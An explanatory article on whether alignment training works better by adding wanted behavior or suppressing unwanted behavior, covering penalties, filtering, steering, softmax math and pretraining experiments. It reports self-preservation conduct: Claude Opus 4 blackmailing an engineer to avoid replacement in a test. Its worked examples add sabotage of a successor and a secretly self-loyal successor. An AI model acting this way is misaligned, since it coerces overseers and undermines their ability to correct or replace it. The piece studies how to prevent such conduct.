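# Adding Desired Behavior versus Suppressing Undesired Behavior in AI Alignment

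## What counts as adding and what counts as suppressing

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as the people responsible for them intend. Developers have two broad ways to do this with a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one small piece after another. They can add behavior they want through examples of good answers, stories about well-behaved AI systems, and written explanations of values. They can also suppress behavior they don't want by deleting bad text from the training data, penalizing bad answers, or training the model to refuse certain requests. Most training programs do both, often in the same step, so it is hard to tell which one produced a result. Any comparison therefore depends on how the two are defined and what would count as one working better than the other.

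### How developers make a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, through the model. The developer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model produces the right name, then continues with senators, dated news items and a remark about the calendar. A model of the same size that has been through the later stages gives only the name and the dates of office.

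A base model already has tendencies, which it learns from the many accounts in its training text of how people and machines act. These tendencies form a prior, the distribution of behavior that exists before a given intervention begins. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for one part of this distribution, the mix of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character, such as an AI assistant.

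Many developers then add a midtraining stage. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages. Midtraining mixes some general web text with more specialized data (code, mathematics, text formatted as instructions). It is shorter than pretraining and longer than the final stages.

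The final stages of training are called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token method of pretraining but applies it to demonstrations, which are conversations where an assistant answers well, and the model is meant to imitate everything in them. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning work on whole answers instead. In the classic recipe, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. A newer kind of reinforcement learning scores answers with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert points out that training on comparisons, unlike imitation alone, also shows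 a model which answers to avoid.

The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in making an openly released model family. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining used 100 billion. Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning followed. The work took about 56 days for the largest model, including nine days of post-training.

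### Changing a model while it runs

Developers can also leave the parameters alone and intervene while the model is producing text. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, which represent the current context. Activation steering alters those numbers on their way from one layer to the next. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks the procedure into three steps: choose a concept, compute the direction that corresponds to it in the space of activations, and add that direction at particular layers as the model writes. The direction is a steering vector. The most common way to compute one, in the notation of *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) slightly simplified, is

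$$v = \bar{b} - \bar{a}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average activation over prompts that exhibit the behavior to elicit, $\bar{a}$ the average over prompts that exhibit the behavior to suppress, $x$ the activation at the moment of intervention, and $\alpha$ the strength of the push.

### The two kinds of intervention

An additive intervention raises the probability of a named desired behavior or supplies data that shows or describes it. A subtractive intervention lowers the probability of a named undesired behavior or removes what would teach it.

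Training can be subtractive in two ways. Omission leaves data out, so the model gets no signal about the behavior. A penalty trains the model to make a given output less probable. This requires an example of that output, which either a person writes or the model produces during training. Because only a penalty uses examples of the unwanted output, there is no reason to expect the two methods to have the same results.

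| Stage | Additive | Subtractive |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | Synthetic documents; upsampling of text that shows the wanted behavior | Data filtering (omission) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations; character training | Refusal training; discarding transcripts that show the unwanted act (omission) |
| Preference tuning and reinforcement learning | Rewards for wanted answers; character training | Negative rewards; the rejected answer in a pair (penalty) |
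| Finished model | Further demonstrations | Unlearning (often a penalty) |
| Run time | Steering toward a trait | Steering away from a trait |

Synthetic documents are articles, stories or papers written by a language model for use as training text, and upsampling raises the share of one kind of document in the training data. Character training is post-training aimed at traits such as curiosity or open-mindedness. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge or behavior. Steering a model away from a trait is subtractive, but it is neither omission nor penalty, because it involves no training.

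### Where the division blurs

Several of these methods could be classified either way, and refusal training is the clearest example. Its purpose is to suppress dangerous answers, but it usually does this by training the model to imitate polite refusals such as "I can't help with that," which adds a behavior.

Training on preference pairs can both add and suppress behavior. The objective rewards a wider gap between the better answer and the worse one, and a model can widen it by making the better answer more probable, the worse one less probable, or both. This also applies to character training. In the version that Lambert describes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the model writes questions relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they express the trait. The aim is to add the trait, but training on these rankings can also suppress the answers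 that express it less well. Character training also involves a good deal of deletion, such as removing stock phrases like "Certainly" from the data.

Even removing data can add something to training. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to remove text about AI systems from a pretraining corpus, and it flagged 9.3 percent of the data. They repeated some of the remaining text to keep the corpus at 500 billion tokens, so the filtered model trained on only about 453.5 billion distinct tokens. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models therefore measures the effect of replacing text about AI with repeated text on other subjects. It is hard to see how a study could avoid a second difference of this kind, since without the repeats the filtered corpus would be smaller.

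With steering, adding and suppressing can be the same operation. Swapping the two sets of prompts in the formula above turns $v$ into $-v$, so subtracting the direction from dishonest to honest is the same as adding the direction from honest to dishonest. This holds only for a single vector, however. When researchers extract a separate vector for each of two opposite traits, the vectors are not exact opposites. Lambert reports a cosine similarity of −0.843 between the vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary", which is an angle of about 147 degrees. Exact opposites would have a similarity of −1 and an angle of 180 degrees. Steering away from solitary is therefore similar to steering toward outgoing, but an experiment can distinguish the two.

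More generally, the distinction blurs because a model's probabilities over possible outputs sum to one, so lowering any of them raises others. The remaining difference, under the two definitions, is which behavior is named. An additive intervention names the behavior to make more likely, while a penalty names only the behavior to make less likely and leaves its replacement largely to the model's prior.

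### One case, method by method

The system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic's published account of the model's pre-release tests, describes a case that illustrates the difference. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails implied that it would soon be replaced with another AI and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the successor as sharing its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred legitimate ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

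*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chats, so the model fell back on its prior, which science fiction had helped to form, when it was given email access and threatened with shutdown. Data filtering aimed at this cause would remove stories in which a machine fights for its survival, while synthetic documents would leave those stories in and add others. Kutasov and colleagues generated stories, not specifically about blackmail, in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing the character it wants Claude to have.

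Demonstrations can closely resemble the problem situation or differ widely from it. In one experiment, the same researchers generated scenarios much like the test, each offering an unethical shortcut, and kept only the transcripts in which the assistant did not take it. This combines omission (discarding the bad transcripts) with addition (training the model to imitate the good ones). In another experiment, a human user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Character training would target a broader trait, perhaps integrity or equanimity about replacement, and rely on that trait to carry over to the test situation.

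On the subtractive side, a negative reward would lower the probability of the threat whenever the model made one in training. But the model would seldom make one in training environments without email access or shutdown notices. The penalty also doesn't determine what the model does instead. It might accept replacement, but it might also leak the affair without bargaining over it, or make the threat in subtler language. Refusal training fits the case badly because it teaches a model to decline requests, and nobody asked for blackmail. Unlearning fits even worse, because a model that had lost the concept of blackmail could not help a victim of it or recognize a blackmail letter in somebody's inbox.

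*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each vector is the model's average activation over stories about one emotion, minus the average across emotions. The Decoder reported that in a similar blackmail test, steering the model toward despair raised the rate of blackmail and steering it toward calm lowered it. A developer could try to reduce blackmail by adding calm or by subtracting despair. These are different interventions because each vector measures an emotion against the average across emotions, not against its opposite.

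### Conduct and capability

Blackmail is a failure of conduct, which is what a model tends to do when it could take several actions. Capability is what a model knows or is able to do, whether or not it tends to do it. Claude Opus 4 could write a threatening email before the test and would still be able to after any sensible repair. With instructions for making a weapon, a developer may instead want to remove the knowledge itself, because a clever prompt can overcome a tendency not to share it.

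Researchers who measure these things usually call conduct "propensity", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the line in much the same place, between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, found a mathematical difference as well. The standard model of a capability, borrowed from educational testing, gives the probability of success on a task as

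$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the transition, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve from zero to one. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply in a second curve that falls once $\theta$ passes an upper limit, which gives a hill with an ideal band between two bounds. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A model with too much risk aversion takes the certain $10, and one with far too little goes for the $500.

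No amount of blackmail is acceptable, but the traits behind it, such as persistence toward a goal, are desirable within a range. An intervention that suppresses persistence too much will also make the model give up on ordinary work.

A model that fails to produce a dangerous recipe may lack the knowledge or may be declining to share it, and the two are easy to confuse in a test score. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list this confusion among the faults of existing propensity tests. To avoid it, they wrote questions so easy that ability could not decide the answer.

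### Four meanings of "works better"

The simplest sense is the size of the effect for a given amount of data. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of advice to users as from about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. Comparisons across stages are less reliable because tokens of pretraining text, preference pairs and reinforcement learning runs have no common unit. Steering uses hardly any data. The amount of steering is instead set by the strength $\alpha$, which does not carry over from one model to another because activations differ in scale. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore expresses $\alpha$ relative to the typical size of the activations at the layer being steered.

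Generalization is whether a change holds in situations unlike the training data. A change can have a large effect on the trained behavior and still generalize poorly. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail scenario, and the model almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have judged the training a success, even though the training had made the test less useful as a warning sign.

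Side effects are unintended changes, such as lost capability, refusals of harmless requests, or a duller style. They matter most when the strength of an intervention can be adjusted, because almost any method looks strong if its side effects are ignored. *How Far Can You Steer?* measures the change in behavior against the change in capability and compares steering vectors along the resulting frontier. Tice and colleagues did the equivalent check for synthetic documents and found an average loss of at most 4 percentage points across seven capability benchmarks.

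Durability is whether a change survives further training. It matters most for early interventions, because anything a developer does in pretraining has to survive the later stages. Tice and colleagues tested durability by giving all their models the same fine-tuning and DPO, and Kutasov and colleagues tested it by continuing with reinforcement learning. In both cases, the benefit of the added documents persisted. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effect lasts only as long as someone keeps applying the vector.

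## Theory: what raising and lowering probabilities does to a model

Demonstrations and penalties both work by changing a model's probabilities over its possible outputs. A short calculation shows why the result of a penalty depends heavily on the model's prior probabilities.

### Logits and the softmax function

For every token it might write next, a language model computes a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$ by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

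$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

Suppose a developer wants to make one output, $y$, more probable. The logarithm of its probability is $z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_y & \text{if } i = y \\ -p_i & \text{if } i \neq y \end{cases}$$

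A training step that raises $\log p_y$ changes the logits by this derivative times the step size $\eta$, so it adds $\eta(1-p_y)$ to the logit of $y$ and subtracts $\eta p_i$ from every other logit $i$. A step that lowers $\log p_y$ subtracts $\eta(1-p_y)$ from the logit of $y$ and adds $\eta p_i$ to every other logit $i$.

A penalty therefore boosts each remaining output in proportion to the probability it already had. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive the same pattern in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* for reinforcement learning in which a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Their version has an extra factor of $p_y$ because their objective uses the probability rather than its logarithm. They conclude that a penalty refines what a model already knows rather than introducing new behavior.

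### A worked example

Suppose that a model faces replacement, as in the blackmail test on Claude Opus 4, and can respond in four ways, with invented probabilities of 0.60 for blackmail, 0.25 for sabotaging its successor, 0.14 for silent compliance and 0.01 for open objection. This example treats each response as a single output with its own logit. A real model writes each response token by token and uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one response also changes the logits of others. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) found that probability can even move to responses with the opposite meaning, depending on how similar the model's internal representations of the responses are.

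One step of size $\eta = 1$ against blackmail lowers its logit by 0.40 and raises the other three by 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 0.402, 0.321, 0.161 and 0.010. Dividing these by their sum, 0.894, gives the new probabilities. Real training uses many more steps, each far smaller.

| | Blackmail | Sabotage | Silent compliance | Open objection |
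|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| One step against blackmail | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Five steps against blackmail | 0.004 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| One step toward open objection | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Five steps toward open objection | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

A developer who measured only blackmail would choose the penalty, because it reduces blackmail more after one step and much more after five. But the combined probability of the two harmful responses, blackmail and sabotage, started at 0.85. Five penalties raise it to 0.91, because almost all the probability that blackmail loses goes to sabotage, while five steps toward open objection lower it to 0.22.

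The additive step also suppresses other responses. It lowers each one's logit in proportion to its probability, so blackmail, the most probable of them, loses the most even though the step doesn't target it. Unlike a penalty, the step also determines where the probability goes.

### The squeezing effect

The table also shows that open objection is rarer after five penalties on blackmail than before them. Silent compliance rises briefly, then falls too.

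A penalty multiplies each probability by a growth factor, which is $e^{\eta p_i}$ for the responses it does not target and $e^{-\eta(1-p_y)}$ for the one it does. The results are then divided by their total, which equals the average factor weighted by the old probabilities, so a response gains only if its factor is above that average. The most likely untargeted response has the largest factor, so it always gains. The other untargeted responses may gain or lose. At the first step against blackmail, the average is 0.894 and all three alternatives gain. By the third step, the average has risen to 1.26, and from then on only sabotage gains.

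*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) calls this the squeezing effect, a term from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a version of it and reproduces it in a small three-class classifier. After ten epochs (passes through the data) of training on class 0, penalizing only class 1 made both class 1 and class 2 less probable, while class 0 became more probable. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) applies the same reasoning to agents trained by reinforcement learning, where a penalty might encourage a mistake.

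Squeezing is worst when the penalized output is already improbable. After five steps, blackmail has a probability of only 0.004, so a sixth step can barely reduce it. But that step still raises the logit of sabotage by 0.90, and sabotage gains probability mostly from other responses. Silent compliance, one of the two acceptable responses, drops from 0.09 to 0.04.

This matters for DPO because the model being trained often wrote neither the chosen nor the rejected answer, so both may be improbable from the start. Mouiche and Bahi measured what DPO did to Pythia-410M, a small open model, on a standard set of human preferences. The gap between chosen and rejected answers widened by 14.45 log units, as intended, but both became less likely. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.90, making them roughly 150,000 times less likely, and that of the rejected answers fell by 26.35. The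 log-probability of the model's own top choices rose by 5.85.

A model's most probable continuations aren't necessarily good. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) includes answers from models after DPO that thank the user over and over or repeat one garbled question until the text ends. These answers are consistent with a distribution that puts too much probability on a few continuations.

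These failures come from how DPO applies its penalty, so they are not evidence against every use of negative examples. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that already had low probability but still influence training too strongly. Mouiche and Bahi shrink the penalty on a rejected answer as that answer becomes improbable. With this change, the log-probability of the chosen answers rose by about 1.2, whereas without it the log-probability had fallen by 11.90. The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew less (8.48 log units in one version), which suggests that much of the original gap came from pushing down answers that were already unlikely enough.

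### The same penalty with a better prior

If the prior is reversed, open objection has a probability of 0.60, silent compliance 0.25, blackmail 0.14 and sabotage 0.01. One unit step against blackmail changes these to 0.74, 0.22, 0.04 and 0.01. The penalty removes most of the blackmail, and squeezing moves the probability to open objection, the best response, even though no one specified it as the target.

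An additive step works less well here. One step toward open objection raises its probability to 0.73, about the same level as the penalty did, but leaves blackmail at 0.10. When most of the distribution is already good and the unwanted behavior is a small part of it, penalizing that behavior directly is the more efficient way to remove it. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving extra weight to penalties in a similar case, when the model's prior is strong, and the models in their experiments already had considerable mathematical ability.

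The order of interventions should therefore matter. After five steps toward open objection, the model gives blackmail a probability of 0.12 and sabotage 0.10. One penalty against blackmail then lowers blackmail to 0.03 and sabotage to 0.07, while open objection rises from 0.69 to 0.84. When applied to the original prior, the same penalty increased sabotage by 11 percentage points.

Training can add open objection only if something supplies examples of it. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces, and this model objects openly in one run out of a hundred, so rewards alone would depend on the prior about as much as penalties do. Demonstrations and synthetic documents avoid this problem because they come from outside the model. The contrast in the table is between a demonstration and a penalty, and does not apply to rewards in general.

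### A loss with no floor

Developers train a model by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's behavior is from what they want. For imitation, the loss is $-\log p_y$, which reaches its minimum of zero when the model produces $y$ with probability 1. The upward push on $y$'s logit is $1-p_y$, so it shrinks toward zero as training approaches that minimum.

The simplest way to lower a log-probability is to reverse the sign of the usual loss and minimize $\log p_y$. This is called gradient ascent because it increases the loss that ordinary training decreases. As $p_y$ approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the new loss has no minimum and training has no natural end. The updates to the logit also get larger as $p_y$ falls. In the worked example, the first step lowers the logit of blackmail by 0.40, and the sixth lowers it by almost 1, when the probability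 of blackmail is already close to zero.

In a real model, raising or lowering a probability changes parameters that also support everything else the model does. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied gradient ascent as an unlearning method and called the result catastrophic collapse. Forgetting improved briefly, but the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish.

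Their alternative starts from the DPO loss and drops the chosen answer, which leaves a loss for negative examples only:

$$L = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_y}{p_y^{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_y^{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the model gave to $y$ before the intervention, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how soon the brake comes on. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of the plain penalty multiplied by a weight

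$$W = \frac{2\,p_y^{\beta}}{p_y^{\beta} + (p_y^{\text{ref}})^{\beta}}$$

which equals one at the start and shrinks toward zero as $y$ becomes rarer than it used to be. If $\beta$ is 1 and the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the weight is 0.18. As $\beta$ approaches zero the brake disappears and the method turns back into gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues also prove how much more slowly the damage builds up under negative preference optimization in a simple case, where a two-class classifier has at least as many parameters as examples to forget and those examples have little in common. The parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimization.

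The brake limits how far the model moves but doesn't affect the direction. In the original example, five steps of negative preference optimization against blackmail, with $\beta = 1$, leave probabilities of 0.07 for blackmail, 0.73 for sabotage, 0.19 for silent compliance and 0.01 for open objection. The weight falls to 0.28 by the fifth step, so training affects the other responses less than the plain penalty did, but sabotage still gains most of the probability that blackmail lost. In the unlearning experiments, the version of the method that did best also had an additive part, which trained the model on material it was supposed to keep.

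Penalties in reinforcement learning mostly avoid the problem without a special loss. In the formula of Zhu and colleagues, the push on the penalized token is proportional to $p_y(1-p_y)$, so it shrinks toward zero as the token becomes rare. A model that has stopped making an error also no longer produces examples of it to penalize. The lack of a lower bound is a defect of repeatedly pushing down the log-probability of stored examples. It would explain why that method harms models, but it can't explain a general weakness of suppression.

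### The argument that prohibitions are the sounder basis

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that developers should mainly teach models what people reject, which is the opposite of what most of the work discussed so far concludes. This position paper offers a theory to explain other researchers' results and reports no experiments of its own.

Cheng argues that it is easier to say what is wrong with an answer than to say which of two answers is better. Which answer is better depends on context, because the reader's expertise affects both the right level of detail and what counts as helpful, which in turn affects what counts as concise. A choice between two answers reduces all of this to one bit. That bit may reflect a superficial feature, such as whether the answer agrees with the person judging it, and a model trained on these choices then learns to flatter. By contrast,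 a factual error, a contradiction or a set of instructions for violence is either present or absent. A reviewer can check for such faults without knowing anyone's full preferences, and the list of them is finite.

Cheng then claims that prohibitions converge. Each one rules out some possible answers, and no later prohibition allows them again, so after enough prohibitions the remaining answers are approximately acceptable. Cheng draws an analogy to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirming cases can prove it.

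The worked example supports part of this. A filter that discards every blackmail response and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged gives probabilities of 0.625 for sabotage, 0.35 for silent compliance and 0.025 for open objection. If the filter also discards sabotage, the probabilities become 0.93 for silent compliance and 0.07 for open objection. Filtering out both behaviors therefore works if silent compliance is good enough, as Cheng predicts, but filtering out only blackmail makes sabotage the most common response. So the argument requires either a complete list of undesired behaviors or a prior in which the behaviors missing from the list are rare. Cheng accepts the second condition when explaining why negative-only training succeeds, since the model's prior has to supply the correct answers.

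Unlike a filter, training can let one penalty undo another. Suppose we start again from the original prior and combine one unit step against blackmail with one unit step against sabotage. The penalty on sabotage shifts probability mostly to the most likely alternative, blackmail. The result is 0.68 for blackmail, 0.14 for sabotage, 0.17 for silent compliance and 0.01 for open objection. Repeating the combined step raises blackmail to 0.75. The loss has no lower bound, so pushing the probability of sabotage toward zero can keep lowering it, however common blackmail becomes.

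A developer can prevent this by penalizing each response as often as the model produces it, as reinforcement learning does. The combined probability of the two harmful responses then falls during training. But the boost to the remaining responses is still proportional to their probability, so silent compliance starts ahead and its lead over open objection keeps growing. Here the prohibitions produce acceptable behavior but never the best behavior. Cheng concedes something similar about helpfulness, creativity and tone, and would leave them to positive training.

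Prohibitions are also probably not always more discrete than desired behaviors. Cheng lists revealing private information as an enumerable violation, but whether a disclosure is a violation depends on whose information it is and who is asking. In mathematics the desired behavior can be the discrete one, since a problem may have one correct answer and endless wrong ones. An automatic check that identifies the wrong answers identifies the right one equally well.

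Cheng's point about the quality of labels still holds, because the softmax derivation assumes that the developer has identified the right response. If people's judgments of what is better are systematically biased and their judgments of what is wrong are not, then raising the probability of a "preferred" answer may teach the model to flatter, and the derivation would not reveal this. Judgments about faults would then be the better source of information, but a developer could use them to select good demonstrations just as well as to assign penalties.

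### Five explanations of an asymmetry

If one approach works better than the other, there are at least five possible explanations. More than one may be true, but they lead to different predictions.

1. A penalty leaves the replacement unspecified. This is the explanation that the worked example illustrates. It predicts that penalties fail where the next most likely behavior is also bad and succeed where it is good, and that adding even a few demonstrations of a good alternative should repair a failing penalty. It also predicts a difference between conduct and capability. A model that has to give up blackmail must do something else in that situation, and it matters what. A model that has to lose the recipe for a weapon can replace it with almost any wrong answer, so suppression should look relatively better there.

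2. Wanted and unwanted behaviors differ in number and variety. If there are a thousand ways to misbehave and a few ways to behave well, each demonstration excludes all thousand at once and each penalty excludes one. If the faults form a short list and good answers are endlessly varied, as Cheng maintains, the advantage goes to penalties. The explanation therefore predicts no fixed winner. The better approach should change from task to task, according to which set is smaller and more uniform. The simplest version already has a problem, since Zhu and colleagues found that penalties alone could often match standard reinforcement learning in mathematics, where wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones.

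3. Penalties hide a mechanism without removing it. Making a response improbable requires only a change at the end of the computation that produces it, and the machinery for planning a threat could remain intact behind a lowered logit. If so, behavior that a penalty has suppressed should come back after a little further training, or under unusual prompts, or when someone alters the model's activations. Omission should leave less to recover, because the model never learned the behavior from the missing data. This explains an asymmetry only if demonstrations hide less than penalties do, and the softmax gives no reason to expect that, since a demonstration also works by lowering the logits of the alternatives. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same further training and compare what returns.

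4. A model must represent a behavior to avoid it. On this view, a model that has never encountered manipulation has no concept of it to steer away from, and may fall into it without any internal sign that a developer could detect or penalize. The explanation predicts that omission backfires for conduct, and that showing a model the unwanted behavior first makes later suppression work better. That separates it from the previous explanation, which favors omission. One experiment by Ren looks like support. Ordinary fine-tuning imitates only the chosen answers in the preference data, but Ren also had a model imitate the rejected ones before DPO pushed them down. An AI judge, ChatGPT, preferred this model to the ordinary one in 47 percent of comparisons before DPO and in 69 percent after four epochs of it. A second judge, Claude, went from 47 to 60 percent. Ren's own account of the gain has nothing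 to do with concepts, however. Imitating the rejected answers makes them probable, so the penalty no longer lands on improbable outputs and squeezes less. Mouiche and Bahi tried the same preparation on Pythia-410M and found less damage to unrelated answers but no improvement for the chosen ones, which still lost 12.20 log units. Ren also warns against using it when the rejected answers contain sensitive or inappropriate material, which is the case that matters most for safety.

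5. The asymmetry is an artifact of unequal comparisons. A demonstration usually carries more information than a penalty. In the worked example, learning that the right response is open objection, to which the model gave odds of one in a hundred, is worth 6.6 bits, and learning that the response should not be blackmail is worth 1.3. A study that gives each method the same number of examples has given the additive one about five times as much to learn from.

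The fifth explanation has a precise mathematical basis in reinforcement learning. If the derivative of each response's log-probability is weighted by how often the model produces that response, the derivatives sum to zero. Penalizing blackmail whenever it occurs therefore has exactly the same expected effect as rewarding sabotage, silent compliance and open objection whenever they occur. Both lower the logit of blackmail by 0.24 and raise that of sabotage by 0.15, so the problem with penalizing blackmail alone is that it in effect rewards sabotage.

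The equivalence holds on average, and only while the model trains on its own current output. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) examines the baseline, which developers subtract from every reward before training. The baseline determines how many responses count as successes to reinforce and how many as failures to penalize. Shifting it by a constant doesn't change the expected update when the current model generated the responses. When the responses come from another model or an older version, the same shift changes what the model learns, in effect by adding some imitation of those responses.

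*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the resulting weights. If a share $p$ of the responses succeed and a share $q = 1-p$ fail, successes and failures receive the same total weight, $pq$, when the baseline is the average reward. Raising the baseline by $\delta$ changes the weights to $p(q-\delta)$ for successes and $q(p+\delta)$ for failures. For example, if a quarter of the responses succeed and $\delta$ is 0.25, failures get three times the total weight of successes, although the rewards have not changed. Two studies that both describe their method as learning from success and failure may therefore weight the two quite differently.

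If the gap between adding desired behavior and suppressing undesired behavior comes entirely from unequal comparisons, it should shrink as researchers match the amount of information, the source of the responses and the strength of the training. It should disappear once penalties cover every unwanted response and rewards cover every wanted one.

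## Pretraining experiments on conduct

Pretraining is a good stage for comparing adding with removing, because a developer can train models from scratch that differ only in their data. It is also expensive. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000 and trained only one per condition, so small differences between the models may be noise.

### One set of scores, several methods

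An early experiment compared methods while giving each one nearly the same information. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) automatically scored each sentence or line of a training corpus and gave every method the same scores. Their models had 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. They aimed to reduce toxic language, personal information such as phone numbers, and code that breaks Python's style guide.

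Filtering dropped the documents with low average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training constant. The penalty, called unlikelihood training, lowered the probability of each token in a low-scoring segment and trained normally on the other segments. A third method, conditional training, kept all the text and put a "good" or "bad" label in front of every segment. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, and the developer could later ask for good text by supplying the "good" label. Two further methods, which gave more weight to high-scoring segments, reduced the faults only slightly and made the model much less capable.

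Labeling gave the best results overall. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model stayed about as capable on language tasks as one with ordinary training. Filtering came first or second on all three faults. For personal information and code, though, it reduced capability more than any other method, as measured by how far the model's output differed from that of a much larger reference model.

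The penalty was the least consistent method. It greatly reduced toxicity but barely changed the other two faults. After ten rounds of adversarial prompting, it was the most robust method for toxicity and the least robust for personal information. The model with the toxicity penalty also became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. A likely cause is that the penalty applied to every token in a bad sentence, including ordinary words also needed in good sentences. The cause can't be the missing lower bound that makes gradient ascent destructive, because the unlikelihood loss for a token $y$, $-\log(1-p_y)$, has a minimum of zero, and its push on the logit of $y$, $-p_y$, fades as the token becomes rare.

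When the methods had the same information, leaving out the bad text worked fairly well, penalizing it worked unreliably, and keeping it but marking it as bad worked best. Adding the labels earlier also helped. The score for personal information (lower is better) was 0.0013 when labels were present throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when they appeared only in the second half, and 0.0023 when they appeared only in the last tenth. But Korbak and colleagues added no new text, so their experiments can't show whether supplying good examples works better than removing bad ones.

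### Aligned documents and a blocklist

Tice and colleagues made that comparison with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They tested whether a model's conduct in the role of an AI depends on what its training text says about AI. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 test questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The questions form two sets, an article set of 2,671 based on articles and podcasts about AI risk and a textbook set of 1,503 based on a textbook.

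For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action and explains why it avoided the alternative. They wrote about as many in which the AI takes the misaligned action, but none for the textbook questions. The documents included research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts and science fiction. They made up about 1 percent of the tokens for the models that received them throughout training. The filtered model was instead trained without the 9.3 percent of web text that the blocklist flagged and without 7.9 percent of the midtraining data.

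The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. "At the end" means the documents appeared only in the final billion tokens of training and made up half of those tokens. The last column covers the article questions after identical post-training, without a system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before a conversation).

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
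|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Misaligned documents at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Aligned documents at the end | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Filtered, aligned documents throughout | 4 | 4 | 16 |

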